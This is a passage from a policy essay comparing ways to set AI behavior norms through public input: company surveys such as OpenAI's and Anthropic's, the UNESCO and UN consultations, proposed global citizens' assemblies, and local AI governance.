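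The disagreements may be more useful than the average. They clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to find rules that would reduce them. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec, and the Ranker tested whether these brought the Spec closer to the participants' views. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes.

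A serious drawback of ranking answers one request at a time is that people may overlook things a rule for everyone has to take into account. OpenAI notes that someone could approve of an erotic reply without considering children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent. It concluded that it needed methods that give people more context and more time to deliberate.

A full second round does not appear to have followed by early December 2026, but OpenAI published the data and a smaller follow-up. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Some contradict each other. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, while another was to point out the drawbacks for women.

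The follow-up tested whether these criteria could predict people's choices. In it, 982 participants, 685 returning and 297 new, ranked fresh answers to 140 of the requests. When one answer met the criteria better than another, individual participants preferred it a little over 60 percent of the time. The criteria predicted the group's average ranking better, putting about 75 percent of pairs in the right order. That is useful to a company that has to choose one default, but many people would have chosen differently.

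The release also gives some reason to doubt the earlier 80 percent figure. On the original answers, the participants' own criteria matched the group's ranking in only about 61 percent of pairs. The Model Spec is unlikely to predict people's preferences that much better than criteria they wrote and rated themselves. Either the two figures come from different calculations, or the Ranker relied heavily on its earlier training.

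Outside researchers have also started to use the data. For *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), five computer science students each chose from 15 requests on which OpenAI's participants had disagreed most. They ranked the answers while thinking aloud, worked through the considerations behind the request, and then discussed whether their view had changed. Five students cannot represent the public, but their sessions lasted an hour or more, which allowed the kind of reflection that OpenAI's study lacked.

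### Users are not the public

The largest exercise of this kind interviewed Claude users rather than the general public. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part, in 70 languages. Their most common hope was to do better work (19 percent), and their most common concern was that AI is unreliable (27 percent).

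Such interviews can tell a company a lot about its customers. But people without an account could not take part, and some of them may have avoided AI because they dislike or distrust it. Norms for AI behavior can also affect people without accounts, for example when someone else's agent contacts them.

In a second study, Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI. Among those who used it at work every day, 54 percent worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who did not use it at all. On other questions there was almost no difference. For example, 74 percent of the heaviest users wanted the government involved in AI, as did 71 percent of the public as a whole. A company that surveys only its users cannot tell on which questions their views differ from the public's.

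Global Dialogues is open to people who do not use AI, but its participants still resemble AI users more than they resemble the general public. In the 2026 round, over half used AI daily both at work and in their personal lives, compared with about 6 percent of Americans in Anthropic's survey. The questions and countries differ, but probably not enough to explain such a wide gap. Some teams with OpenAI grants had already run into this problem, finding that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

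### Is voting on answers deliberation?

CIP describes its sessions as deliberative, but participants can only see other people's reasons, not question them. Someone who thinks an answer rests on a mistake can vote against it but cannot tell its author why. Konya and colleagues list this lack of direct interaction among the limits of their method, though they also defend it as a deliberate choice that reduces bias.

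Konya and colleagues still looked for signs that people's views changed. After the first two dialogues in a series, more participants said that the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. In the third, support for a policy rose after people had assessed each of its clauses. Konya and colleagues call this basic evidence of deliberation. The evidence is weak because there was no control group, and people may come to like a policy more simply because it is familiar. CIP's reports on the agent and wealth rounds contain no before-and-after comparison.

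CIP replies that the format does more than a poll, because people explain their views and respond to the ideas of others. It calls the 2026 round a "structured global dialogue" and says it was not a nationally representative poll. Participants in a Global Dialogue can also read and judge what people in other countries have written. This is an advantage over Stanford's forums on AI, in which people deliberated only with others from their own country.

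People may not need to talk to one another for their opinions to develop. The *DeliberationBench* participants talked only to a chatbot, and their opinions still shifted. But they could ask questions and get replies, which people can't do when they vote on short answers.

The wealth round shows how this can be a problem. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent of participants chose free public services and only 10 percent chose cash. But when asked how a global fund should deliver its resources, 67 percent chose cash paid directly to people, and 9 percent chose government grants or better public services. CIP suspects that people want public services but do not trust their governments to provide them, which is plausible because 56 percent said they distrusted their government. In a small group, someone could have pointed out the tension and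 asked the others what they meant.

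## The case for consultation through UNESCO and the United Nations

The argument for consulting the public through UNESCO and the United Nations rests on the power of governments to pass laws that every company in their markets has to obey. Without such a law, a company can ignore what the public tells it. Nearly every state belongs to both organizations. When their members adopt a text after a public consultation, governments have accepted it, and officials can cite it when they draft national laws.

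Small countries have the most to gain. Peru could ban romantic chatbots for teenagers on its own, but a developer might find it cheaper to leave the Peruvian market than to build a separate product for it. Leaving a hundred countries that had adopted the same standard would cost far more. The Group of Seven, the OECD and a series of AI summits have also discussed rules for AI, but only the UN includes all countries on formally equal terms. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) treats this universality as both the UN's main advantage and its main difficulty, since it is hard to get every country to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

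### How UNESCO wrote its Recommendation

In November 2019 UNESCO's members asked its director-general to prepare an international standard on the ethics of AI in the form of a recommendation, which is weaker than a treaty. Under UNESCO's constitution, members must submit an adopted recommendation to their national authorities within a year, but they don't have to turn it into law.

The director-general appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020, balanced by region. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, chaired the group. She said in the Rathenau Instituut interview *‘Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept’* that earlier guidelines of this kind had all come from the global North, with perhaps one African representative at most. The experts worked online because of the pandemic and finished UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020)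 in six weeks. UNESCO then asked for comments on the draft in three ways.

The first was an online survey open to anyone, which began on July 15, 2020, according to The Business Standard's *Unesco starts global online public consultation on ethics of artificial intelligence*. ActuIA (2020) reported that the deadline was July 31 and that people could answer in English or French. UNESCO counted more than 600 completed responses in its preliminary report, which the blog post *UNESCO AI Ethics Report* (2020) reproduces. Elsewhere, UNESCO published a figure of more than 800, which probably includes people who did not finish.

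UNESCO also held eleven online regional meetings with host countries and institutions, including two for young people. More than 500 people took part. An announcement circulated by IFACCA (2020), a federation of arts councils, mentions experts from 155 countries, as well as Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Stanford University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the preface to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives only totals, so readers cannot tell, for example, how many responses came from Africa or from companies.

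Algora Lab and Mila ran the third part, the public workshops. *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne et al., 2021) is the team's own account of this work. The team recruited and trained local facilitators and gave them illustrated scenarios of AI in everyday life. The facilitators helped find participants and ran the sessions in their own languages.

In 37 workshops, 287 people met in groups of eight to ten for nearly three hours. They judged whether the draft dealt with the ethical problems in a scenario and whether its proposals were relevant and workable. They could also suggest other wording. Another 324 people attended 11 shorter sessions, which the team did not regard as full deliberation because participants had too little time to exchange arguments or reach a common decision.

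The consultation produced more than 50,000 comments. The 24 experts revised the text between mid-August and September 7. Even if they had divided the comments evenly, each would have had to read about 2,000 in three weeks, so they must have relied heavily on summaries.

Governments then took over, and just over half of UNESCO's members took part in the negotiations in April and June 2021. Progress was slow. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), delegates covered so little of the text in the first week that the chair arranged three weeks of informal talks, in which 130 experts from 70 countries considered more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. Delegates agreed to withdraw many of their amendments when nobody else supported them. UNESCO's members adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on November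 23, 2021, two years after asking for it and a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### From comments to the adopted text

Comparing the successive versions shows what changed after the public consultation and what changed after governments negotiated.

| Subject | May 2020, before consultation | September 2020, after consultation | June 2021, after negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people should live together | "Living in harmony" | "Living in harmony and peace" | "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" |
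| Sharing code and data | Transparency does not usually include it | Transparency may require it where serious harm to human rights is likely | Kept |
| Knowing that an algorithm is behind a decision | Not in the section on transparency | A right | Kept, but no longer called a right |

The first row is the clearest case of a comment reaching the adopted text. Ruttkamp-Bloem told the Rathenau Instituut that the experts had built this value from African, Latin American and Asian ideas, including Ubuntu, an African philosophy she summarized as "I am because we are." During the consultation, some regions asked UNESCO to add peace, which they saw as the only way to live in harmony. The experts added the word to the heading and wrote a sentence saying that peace should be promoted throughout the life of an AI system. When governments negotiated the passage, the United Kingdom asked where it came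 from. The answer, given in the official report, was three African scholars' accounts of Ubuntu. The word "harmony" disappeared from the heading, but peace and the idea of interconnection stayed.

The provision on code has a more practical effect, and its origin is harder to trace. The experts reversed their position between May and September, so the consultation may well have persuaded them. But the preliminary report's summary of the comments does not mention code, and no published explanation links the change to anyone's request. Singapore later objected that the text did not specify who should receive the code, and that this could threaten privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity, but the other states kept the provision.

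Negotiation weakened the provision on algorithmic decisions. Some governments did not want to recognize rights beyond those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the final text says that people should be informed but does not give them a right to be informed. States also changed a line about harmonizing AI law around the world to one about developing it, after some argued that nobody had a mandate to harmonize national laws and that a variety of rules might be useful. That change is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes this route will lead to one worldwide rule on chatbots.

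GPD (2020), a digital-rights group, asked UNESCO to remove "fairness," "moral values" and "quality of life" because international law does not clearly define them. The September draft kept "fairness" and "quality of life," but in the preamble it replaced "moral values" with "human rights, values and principles," much as GPD wanted. GPD had also asked that people be able to challenge decisions made by AI, and the September draft added a possible remedy against unfair ones. Other groups may have asked for the same things, so this does not prove that GPD caused either change.

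The Recommendation is mostly about what governments should do, and little of it is about how AI systems should behave. It does contain at least one norm for AI behavior, which is that states should make sure users can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system that imitates one. A government could easily turn that into law, and a developer could test whether a model complies. The Recommendation has no rule on romantic chatbots, which were not yet a mass product when it was written.

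### The UN advisory body

The UN's own consultation began two years later and focused more on institutions than on ethics. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published that December, set out five principles, along with seven functions for international institutions. The functions ranged from assessing the science to monitoring and enforcing rules, but the report left open which institutions should perform them.

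The body then invited written comments and received more than 250, from over 150 organizations and about 100 individuals. It also held 18 meetings with specialists, surveyed experts about risks and opportunities, and sent members to regional events. By its own count, it consulted more than 2,000 people. Most of them already worked on AI or its regulation, and the body did not draw a sample of the public.

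The final report, in September 2024, replaced the list of functions with specific proposals, including an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a fund for countries with little computing power and a small AI office within the UN. The body decided against recommending an international AI agency for the time being. The final report gives reasons for its proposals but generally doesn't credit them to particular submissions, so people outside the process can't tell whether a comment from, for example, a Kenyan teachers' union changed the text.

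Governments acted quickly on two of the proposals, a scientific panel and a dialogue. They committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted that same month, and the UN General Assembly set them up in August 2025.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. They review existing research and publish an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Their remit excludes military uses of AI. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), they completed the first report in three months. The panel does not consult the public. It gives governments a common account of the evidence,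 which should make it harder for them to defend a position by disputing basic facts.

At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others discuss that report and the rules they want. Before the first session, the United Nations invited written input from states, companies, universities, technical experts and civil society on four broad themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. States and organizations could also apply to co-chair a thematic discussion. States had to nominate a minister or someone of similar rank, and organizations a senior representative.

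Organized groups made good use of the invitation. ORBICOM (2026), a UNESCO-sponsored network of university chairs in communication, sent a joint submission in April. In Latin America and the Caribbean, Globethics (2026) collected the views of 30 civil-society organizations and academic institutions from ten countries, along with some international groups active there. It did this through a survey, a webinar on June 19 and a meeting on June 24, less than two weeks before the session opened. The resulting document could still influence what people said in Geneva, but probably came too late to change the agenda.

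According to the program in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), governments had a two-hour plenary on the first morning, July 6, 2026, and everyone else had one hour. At least two of that afternoon's thematic discussions ran at the same time, so an organization that could afford to send only one person had to choose between them.

Other counts of attendance are well above the 2,200 reported by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organizations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Some of these counts may include people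 who registered but did not attend, or who followed online. Even with 2,200 participants, most would not have time to speak in a two-day meeting.

The session's main product was an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published on September 8. It describes where views seemed to converge and commits no government to anything. According to the Center on International Cooperation, protecting children from AI-related harm stood out among the recurring themes. Developers already face a related question about whether chatbots should engage in romantic talk with teenagers, since a rule against it is one way to protect them. But it is much easier to agree that children need protection than to agree on what a chatbot should say to a 16-year-old who tells it she loves it.

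The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and its co-chairs are to work toward common understandings on priority areas. The Dialogue so far has no mandate comparable to UNESCO's, which was to write a text for adoption. Supporters can still fairly ask for patience, because UNESCO's process had produced only a rough draft in its first months. The political setting is also difficult. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing rift between the two countries whose companies build most of the leading models.

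### Whom these consultations hear

The most common objection is that open consultations hear from people who are already organized or well connected. To respond to a UN call for input, someone has to know about it, read a long document, write in one of a few languages and believe that an official will read the answer. A company with a policy department can do this easily, but a parent worried about a daughter's romantic relationship with a chatbot is unlikely to hear of the call.

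Even UNESCO's workshops, which tried hardest to reach beyond specialists, had this problem. Of the participants, 73 percent had a university degree, and 65 percent of those who answered a survey afterward were aged 18 to 34. The organizers found facilitators through their own academic, professional, diplomatic and personal networks, and people without an internet connection could not join. The workshops did better in other respects. Women made up 49 percent of participants, and 41 percent of survey respondents said they belonged to a marginalized group. Noiseau and colleagues accept that the group did not represent the world's population, but they reasonably respond that they aimed to collect arguments rather than measure opinion.

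Defenders of the intergovernmental route reply that later stages correct for this bias. Even if comments come mostly from educated people in rich countries, regional meetings bring in people from other places, and then every government has a chance to change the text. Some evidence supports this. During the consultation, participants asked for more attention to the gap between countries that produce AI and countries that only use it, and the September draft included an obligation of solidarity on the most technologically advanced countries. A value with African roots also survived negotiation with governments unfamiliar with it. A survey of AI companies' customers would probably not have produced either result.

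But this corrects for nationality much more than for class or education. Noiseau and colleagues found that common positions were easiest to see in countries that held several workshops and whose participants had similar education, social class and knowledge of AI. A regional meeting of officials and professors in Nairobi adds a Kenyan perspective, but not necessarily that of a Kenyan who left school at 14. The host governments and institutions that helped organize UNESCO's regional meetings could also influence who came.

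Governments also do not always speak for the people they govern. Indigenous participants from several countries, who met separately as part of the UNESCO workshops, called their inclusion tokenistic. They felt UNESCO had already fixed the agenda and the results, and they objected to being consulted so late. They wanted to help write the first draft, so more regional meetings would not have resolved their objection. Noiseau and colleagues largely accepted the criticism and blamed the tight schedule for some of the problem.

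Negotiation also gives governments a chance to remove protections that their own citizens may want. Iran and Russia tried and failed to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights over local customs. Russia succeeded in adding that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis." But UNESCO published these interventions with the countries' names, so Russians can find out what their government asked for. OpenAI users cannot find out which employee argued for or against a line in the Model Spec. UNESCO's process is more accountable in this respect, though only for the negotiation between states and not for the consultation before it.

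Civil-society groups want the UN to be equally open about how it uses public comments. According to the Global Network Initiative, small discussion groups at a meeting in Geneva during the week of the Dialogue largely agreed that the UN had created places to talk but had not shown how contributions affected the outcome or given affected communities real influence. The UN could address the first complaint with little effort by publishing a table that lists each group of comments, the drafters' response and the resulting change. Giving those communities influence is harder, which is one reason some reformers want to add a track for ordinary citizens to the Dialogue.

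The intergovernmental route also falls short of its claim to include everyone. The United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was not a member of UNESCO when states negotiated the Recommendation and could attend only as an observer. It rejoined in 2023 but announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. Other governments can still regulate American products in their own markets, but without assured help from the one government with direct authority over the companies that write many of the most widely used behavior documents.

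## The case for a global citizens' assembly on AI

Supporters of a global citizens' assembly want a body that neither companies nor governments control. Companies pick the questions for their own forums, and governments make the final decisions at the UN. A worldwide lottery would choose the assembly's members, who would debate one another across borders.

Members of a global citizens' assembly would be chosen by lottery, so nobody could lobby them beforehand, and they would have no election to win or product to sell. They would also have time to learn why others disagree with them. The assembly could bring together people who would never have met in Stanford's forums on AI, such as a mother in Lima who wants chatbots to refuse all romantic talk and a widower in Osaka who finds comfort in it. She might have to explain her view to him, and the two would then have to help write a rule they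 could both accept.

Supporters argue that the idea has precedents outside the West. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) pointed to village assemblies in India and public meetings in East Africa as well as New England town meetings. EU institutions have also recently organized ten cross-border panels, with about 2,000 randomly selected citizens in all, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favor of lottery-based oversight of advanced AI.

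### Two races and a stag hunt

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, make the most ambitious version of the case in their September 2026 essay. The essay is about how fast companies should develop the most advanced models, rather than how a chatbot should talk. But an assembly with enough standing to influence the pace of AI development could also consider norms for AI behavior.

Landemore and Tang start with the question of why AI labs keep racing even when their leaders favor slowing down. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. The race continued because a lab that slows down alone may fall behind. The United States and China are also racing, and American labs and officials use that race as their main argument against binding regulation. If it ended, the labs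 would lose their best excuse for racing each other at home.

In this account, both races resemble a *stag hunt*, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that somebody else will. For AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

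The table illustrates the game with invented numbers. Each number is the value of an outcome to one country, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 4 |

Let p be the probability, in that country's view, that its rival will slow down. Slowing down is the better choice when

10p > 6p + 4(1 − p), which means p > 0.5

A government that sees a 40 percent chance of the other country slowing down will race, even though both countries would be better off slowing down together. If its estimate rises to 60 percent, the government will slow down without anyone forcing it to. This is why Landemore and Tang think the world needs assurance more than it needs a global regulator.

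They argue that assurance requires both verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun on verification by promising independent evaluators the kind of access to their systems that employees have. But the labs hire these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. A citizens' assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of labs and governments could serve as the credible witness.

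The assembly's members could not tell whether a model was dangerous by inspecting it. However, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear, because this is a question of values and doesn't normally require diagnosing a technical emergency. The assembly could therefore set the limits, and evaluators could report whether a system exceeded them. This would fix one weakness in the labs' pledge, which lets them define their own thresholds, but it would not make the measurements credible to the Chinese government, which would still have to trust evaluators working inside American companies.

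### Where the argument needs governments

The stag hunt assumes that leaders value a shared slowdown more than a lead. If the value of racing alone in the table rises from 6 to 12, racing becomes the better choice however likely the rival is to slow down. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance that the rival will slow down no longer gives a leader reason to do the same. President Trump appears to see AI this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins." To influence a government that believes this, an assembly would have to persuade it that winning is worth less, or make racing politically damaging.

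In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration still rejected a slowdown. If the US government can disregard most of its own public, it may not defer to a global assembly in which about 4 percent of members would be American.

Supporters can reasonably answer that such a poll shows a president only that people are uneasy. It doesn't specify a limit or show that people in China would accept the same one. A text that American and Chinese members wrote together might do both, and an opposition politician in the United States could plausibly campaign on it. This is much harder to imagine in China, where no opposition party can compete for power and the organizers would probably need official permission to recruit anyone.

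Landemore accepts that governments have a part to play. A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a three-stage plan. First, within months, the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would use their chatbots to ask users around the world what AI should and should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft "global constitution for AI." People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. If time ran out, the world would at least have the early draft.

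The plan initially relies on the companies it is meant to guide, and Landemore concedes that their models could distort what people tell them. The UN would convene the final assembly, partly to stop the companies from owning the result. Governments would have to supply official standing, money and a commitment to act.

She compares the resulting constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained weight over decades as governments and campaigners cited it. But governments themselves adopted the Declaration, at the UN General Assembly in 1948, and a text written by private citizens would lack that backing until states gave it. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favorable supplies of chips. Only governments and companies can withhold those things, however, so the penalty depends on the parties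 it is supposed to restrain.

Norms for AI behavior depend less on governments than the pace of AI does. One developer could adopt an assembly's rule on romantic chatbots without waiting for the US and Chinese governments or its competitors, and would risk at most losing some customers. An assembly may therefore be more likely to influence these norms than the pace of AI, which is what Landemore and Tang want it to address.

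### What earlier assemblies did

The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis showed that organizers can recruit a hundred ordinary people from around the world. No list of the world's population exists to draw names from, so the organizers drew places instead. A computer picked 100 points on the map, and densely populated areas were more likely to be chosen. Local organizations near each point then recruited a small group of candidates. A second lottery chose one person per place from the combined pool, so that the group roughly matched the world's population on characteristics such as sex, age and education.

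The members met by video between October and December 2021. Throughout, the local organizations interpreted between English and each member's language, and provided a device, an internet connection or a quiet room to members who needed one. Members were also entitled to payment for their time. Without this help, the assembly would have attracted mainly English speakers with good internet connections.

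A member who hears the whole debate through one local interpreter depends heavily on that person's accuracy and fairness, and so does everyone who hears the member's replies. The assembly presented its declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, but no government had promised to act on it.

The "We, the Internet" dialogues reached many more people with a different design. Missions Publiques, a French public participation organization, coordinated them in 2020 with partners in dozens of countries. Groups in each country met separately, online or in person, and followed the same program on the future of the internet, with AI as one of several topics. The dialogues are a precedent for asking thousands of people about AI using shared materials, but not for having them write one text together.

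A later global assembly, on climate and food, had just finished its sessions when organizers presented it at a workshop in March 2026, according to Connected by Data, so there is now more than one example of the basic method. But none of these assemblies has had to write a rule precise enough for a developer to train a model on.

### Five designs and a citizens' track

In 2024 Connected by Data published *Options and Design Considerations for Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, which contains five templates, only one of them for a free-standing assembly. Davies (2024) called the templates practical proposals in *OpenGovHub discussion*.

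| Design | What would happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Review of summits and scientific reports | Citizens examine what leaders and experts have produced and respond to it | Others set the agenda |
| Independent global assembly | A lottery-selected body deliberates on AI in its own right | Nobody has to answer it |
| Distributed dialogues | Local groups in many countries discuss AI, and organizers combine the results | Groups may discuss different things |
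| Collective intelligence online | Large numbers of people contribute through digital tools | Little direct discussion |
| AI within other deliberations | An assembly on another subject, such as climate, also takes up AI | AI gets limited time |

A developer that wants advice on its behavior document would learn most from the review or the independent assembly. Citizens could, for example, read the Model Spec's rule on real-world ties and propose different wording. A climate assembly would be more likely to discuss AI's electricity use.

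The 2026 proposal for a *citizens' track* at the UN combines several of these designs. Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation, which works on citizens' assemblies, started it that March with Switzerland's foreign ministry. They modeled it on a similar track for climate, which was launched at the 2025 UN climate conference and is meant to run alongside the annual negotiations.

The reason for a separate track is that the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and organized groups but leaves out members of the public who belong to no organization. In its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Connected by Data asked for a mandate to make public participation a permanent part of the meeting.

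Under the proposal, a global deliberation on AI would run alongside local community assemblies. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes "docking points" that would connect both to the official process, where officials would set aside time to hear the public's conclusions and engage with them. This is the most useful idea in the proposal, because the 2021 assembly had nothing like it. The organizers also published a case book of more than 80 participatory exercises on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants in total.

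Progress since then has been modest. Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026) reported at the end of July that the goal was for hundreds of community assemblies to contribute to the next UN Dialogue, but that the next steps had no dedicated budget. In September the campaign, which Davies helps to lead, was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for those assemblies. The Dialogue's next session is due in May 2027, so the goal of hundreds of assemblies looks optimistic.

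The coalition launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 hoped to involve 10,000 citizens by the end of 2026, but no results on that scale had appeared by early December. The coalition seems to have survived. Antoine Vergne of Missions Publiques presented a "Coalition for Inclusive AI" at the March workshop, and a group with nearly the same name is among the supporters of the citizens' track. If this is the same coalition, its work now overlaps with a campaign that is short of money.

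### Cost, numbers and mandate

An assembly costs far more than a collective dialogue because it needs interpreters, local hosts and weeks of sessions. Supporters can reply that the cost is small for a rule that might affect a billion users, and that later assemblies could reuse much of the work, such as the briefing materials and the network of hosts.

The source of the money matters more than the amount. AI companies could easily pay for an assembly, but it would then lack independence from them, as their evaluators do. The citizens' track got its seed funding from the University of Sheffield, the Swiss foreign ministry and two other organizations, and relied heavily on unpaid help. This support protects its independence from the companies but will not be enough to run hundreds of assemblies.

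The small number of members is a more awkward problem. Peru has about 0.4 percent of the world's people, so a simple random draw of 100 would have roughly a one-in-three chance of including even one Peruvian, and that person could not speak for the whole country. Supporters reply that members are there to bring reasons rather than to represent nations, and that a hundred people can bring many. If 3 percent of the world's population holds a view, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one person in a random hundred shares it. Whether that person speaks up and is heard depends on the facilitation.

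In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang makes the stronger claim that random groups of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to agree on the same thing. Average answers do tend to match across large random samples, but a jointly written text also depends on who spoke first, which experts came and who drafted it. Organizers could test the claim by giving two assemblies the same question and comparing their recommendations. Tang also acknowledges that most people would never receive an invitation, and wants other venues where they can contribute. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools can expand deliberation beyond its usual limit of tens or hundreds of participants.

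The assembly's authority is also open to question, because nobody elected its members and nobody can vote them out. Landemore, defending the early draft of her constitution, answers that many constitutions now regarded as legitimate came from bodies that excluded women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. This shows that a flawed process can gain legitimacy over time, but it gives a user in 2027 little reason to accept a rule they dislike.

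The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the focus on temporary assemblies and argues for more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behavior. If a company quietly drops a promised rule a year later, a trade union or a parents' association can still object, but an assembly will have disbanded. The citizens' track partly meets this objection, since community assemblies could keep up the pressure locally. Some participants in the March workshop still doubted that the UN would listen, and others worried that only people with time and money would join.

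A company or a UN body could also give an assembly a limited mandate before it meets, by committing to answer every recommendation publicly by a fixed date and to give reasons for each one it rejects. OpenAI could make that commitment about the Model Spec and still have the final say.

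## The case against global exercises

Some of the strongest doubts about a global citizens' assembly come from people who set up assemblies professionally. Shortly before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Claudia Chwalisz and Stefaan Verhulst argued that money should not go to a single global assembly. Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, a foundation that promotes citizens' assemblies, and helped design permanent ones in Paris and Brussels. Verhulst co-founded GovLab, a governance research group in New York.

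Two other objections apply to local exercises as well as global ones. Critics of participatory AI say that a company can gain legitimacy by consulting people without giving them any control. The other objection is that elected governments already have the authority to settle these questions, so more participation adds cost without meeting a need.

### AI localism

*AI localism* means governing AI in the cities, regions and institutions where people use it. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) see two failings in the global alternative. No public authority at the global level has "teeth," so nobody can enforce what an assembly decides, and the recommendations tend to be too broad to carry out. Their example is the Global Assembly on climate, whose declaration included seven one-sentence statements. One was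 that all governments must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement, which gives an environment ministry official very little guidance. They found it hard to identify any concrete effect of that assembly beyond its participants' experience.

Advocates of local engagement argue that it draws on knowledge a global discussion misses, because people in one country may want quite different things from AI in healthcare than people in another. They say it also builds trust, since residents can see a decision and influence it. With enough contact, a community may eventually grant what they call a social license, which is informal consent to a system beyond its legal approval. GovLab's database lists 153 examples of AI localism. Marcucci, González Alarcón and Verhulst (2025) describe cities as first movers in regulating AI and include procurement among their tools. For instance, a city buying a chatbot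 for its housing office could require in the contract that the chatbot tell tenants they are talking to a machine.

Verhulst and Chwalisz would fund local and regional assemblies instead of one global assembly. These would address specific questions, such as how a university's students and teachers may use generative AI. They would also fund AI training for local officials and citizens, as well as local data-sharing rules. For EU legislation, they propose either a series of national assemblies on the same question or assemblies with members from across the EU.

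That last proposal is for an assembly drawn from 27 countries, which is hardly local. Verhulst and Chwalisz therefore seem to care most about whether an assembly advises an authority that can act on its advice, as the EU can by passing laws. They also say they are not rejecting globalism. In a later address in Brussels, summarized in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Chwalisz said that local work should enrich international coordination without replacing it.

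The best reply is that a local body can usually decide whether to use a model but has little say in how the model behaves. A school board in Peru could ban chatbots from its classrooms, but its students would still have ChatGPT on their phones, with the same rule on romance that applies to everyone else. People who work with local governments know the problem. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI program, reported worries about public services coming to depend on suppliers "that answer to no one locally." One participant expected an American company to arrive eventually with something better and cheaper. ai@cam answered that public institutions should set their terms early. Localists would welcome that, but a council's contract covers only the council's own services.

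The complaint about vague recommendations is also weaker for AI behavior than for climate. The climate assembly had to respond to an enormous subject, and a narrower question can get a more specific answer. For example, most participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's dialogue wanted AI agents to ask before taking high-stakes actions. A developer could put such an answer into effect worldwide, though it is just as free to ignore it.

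### Legitimacy without power

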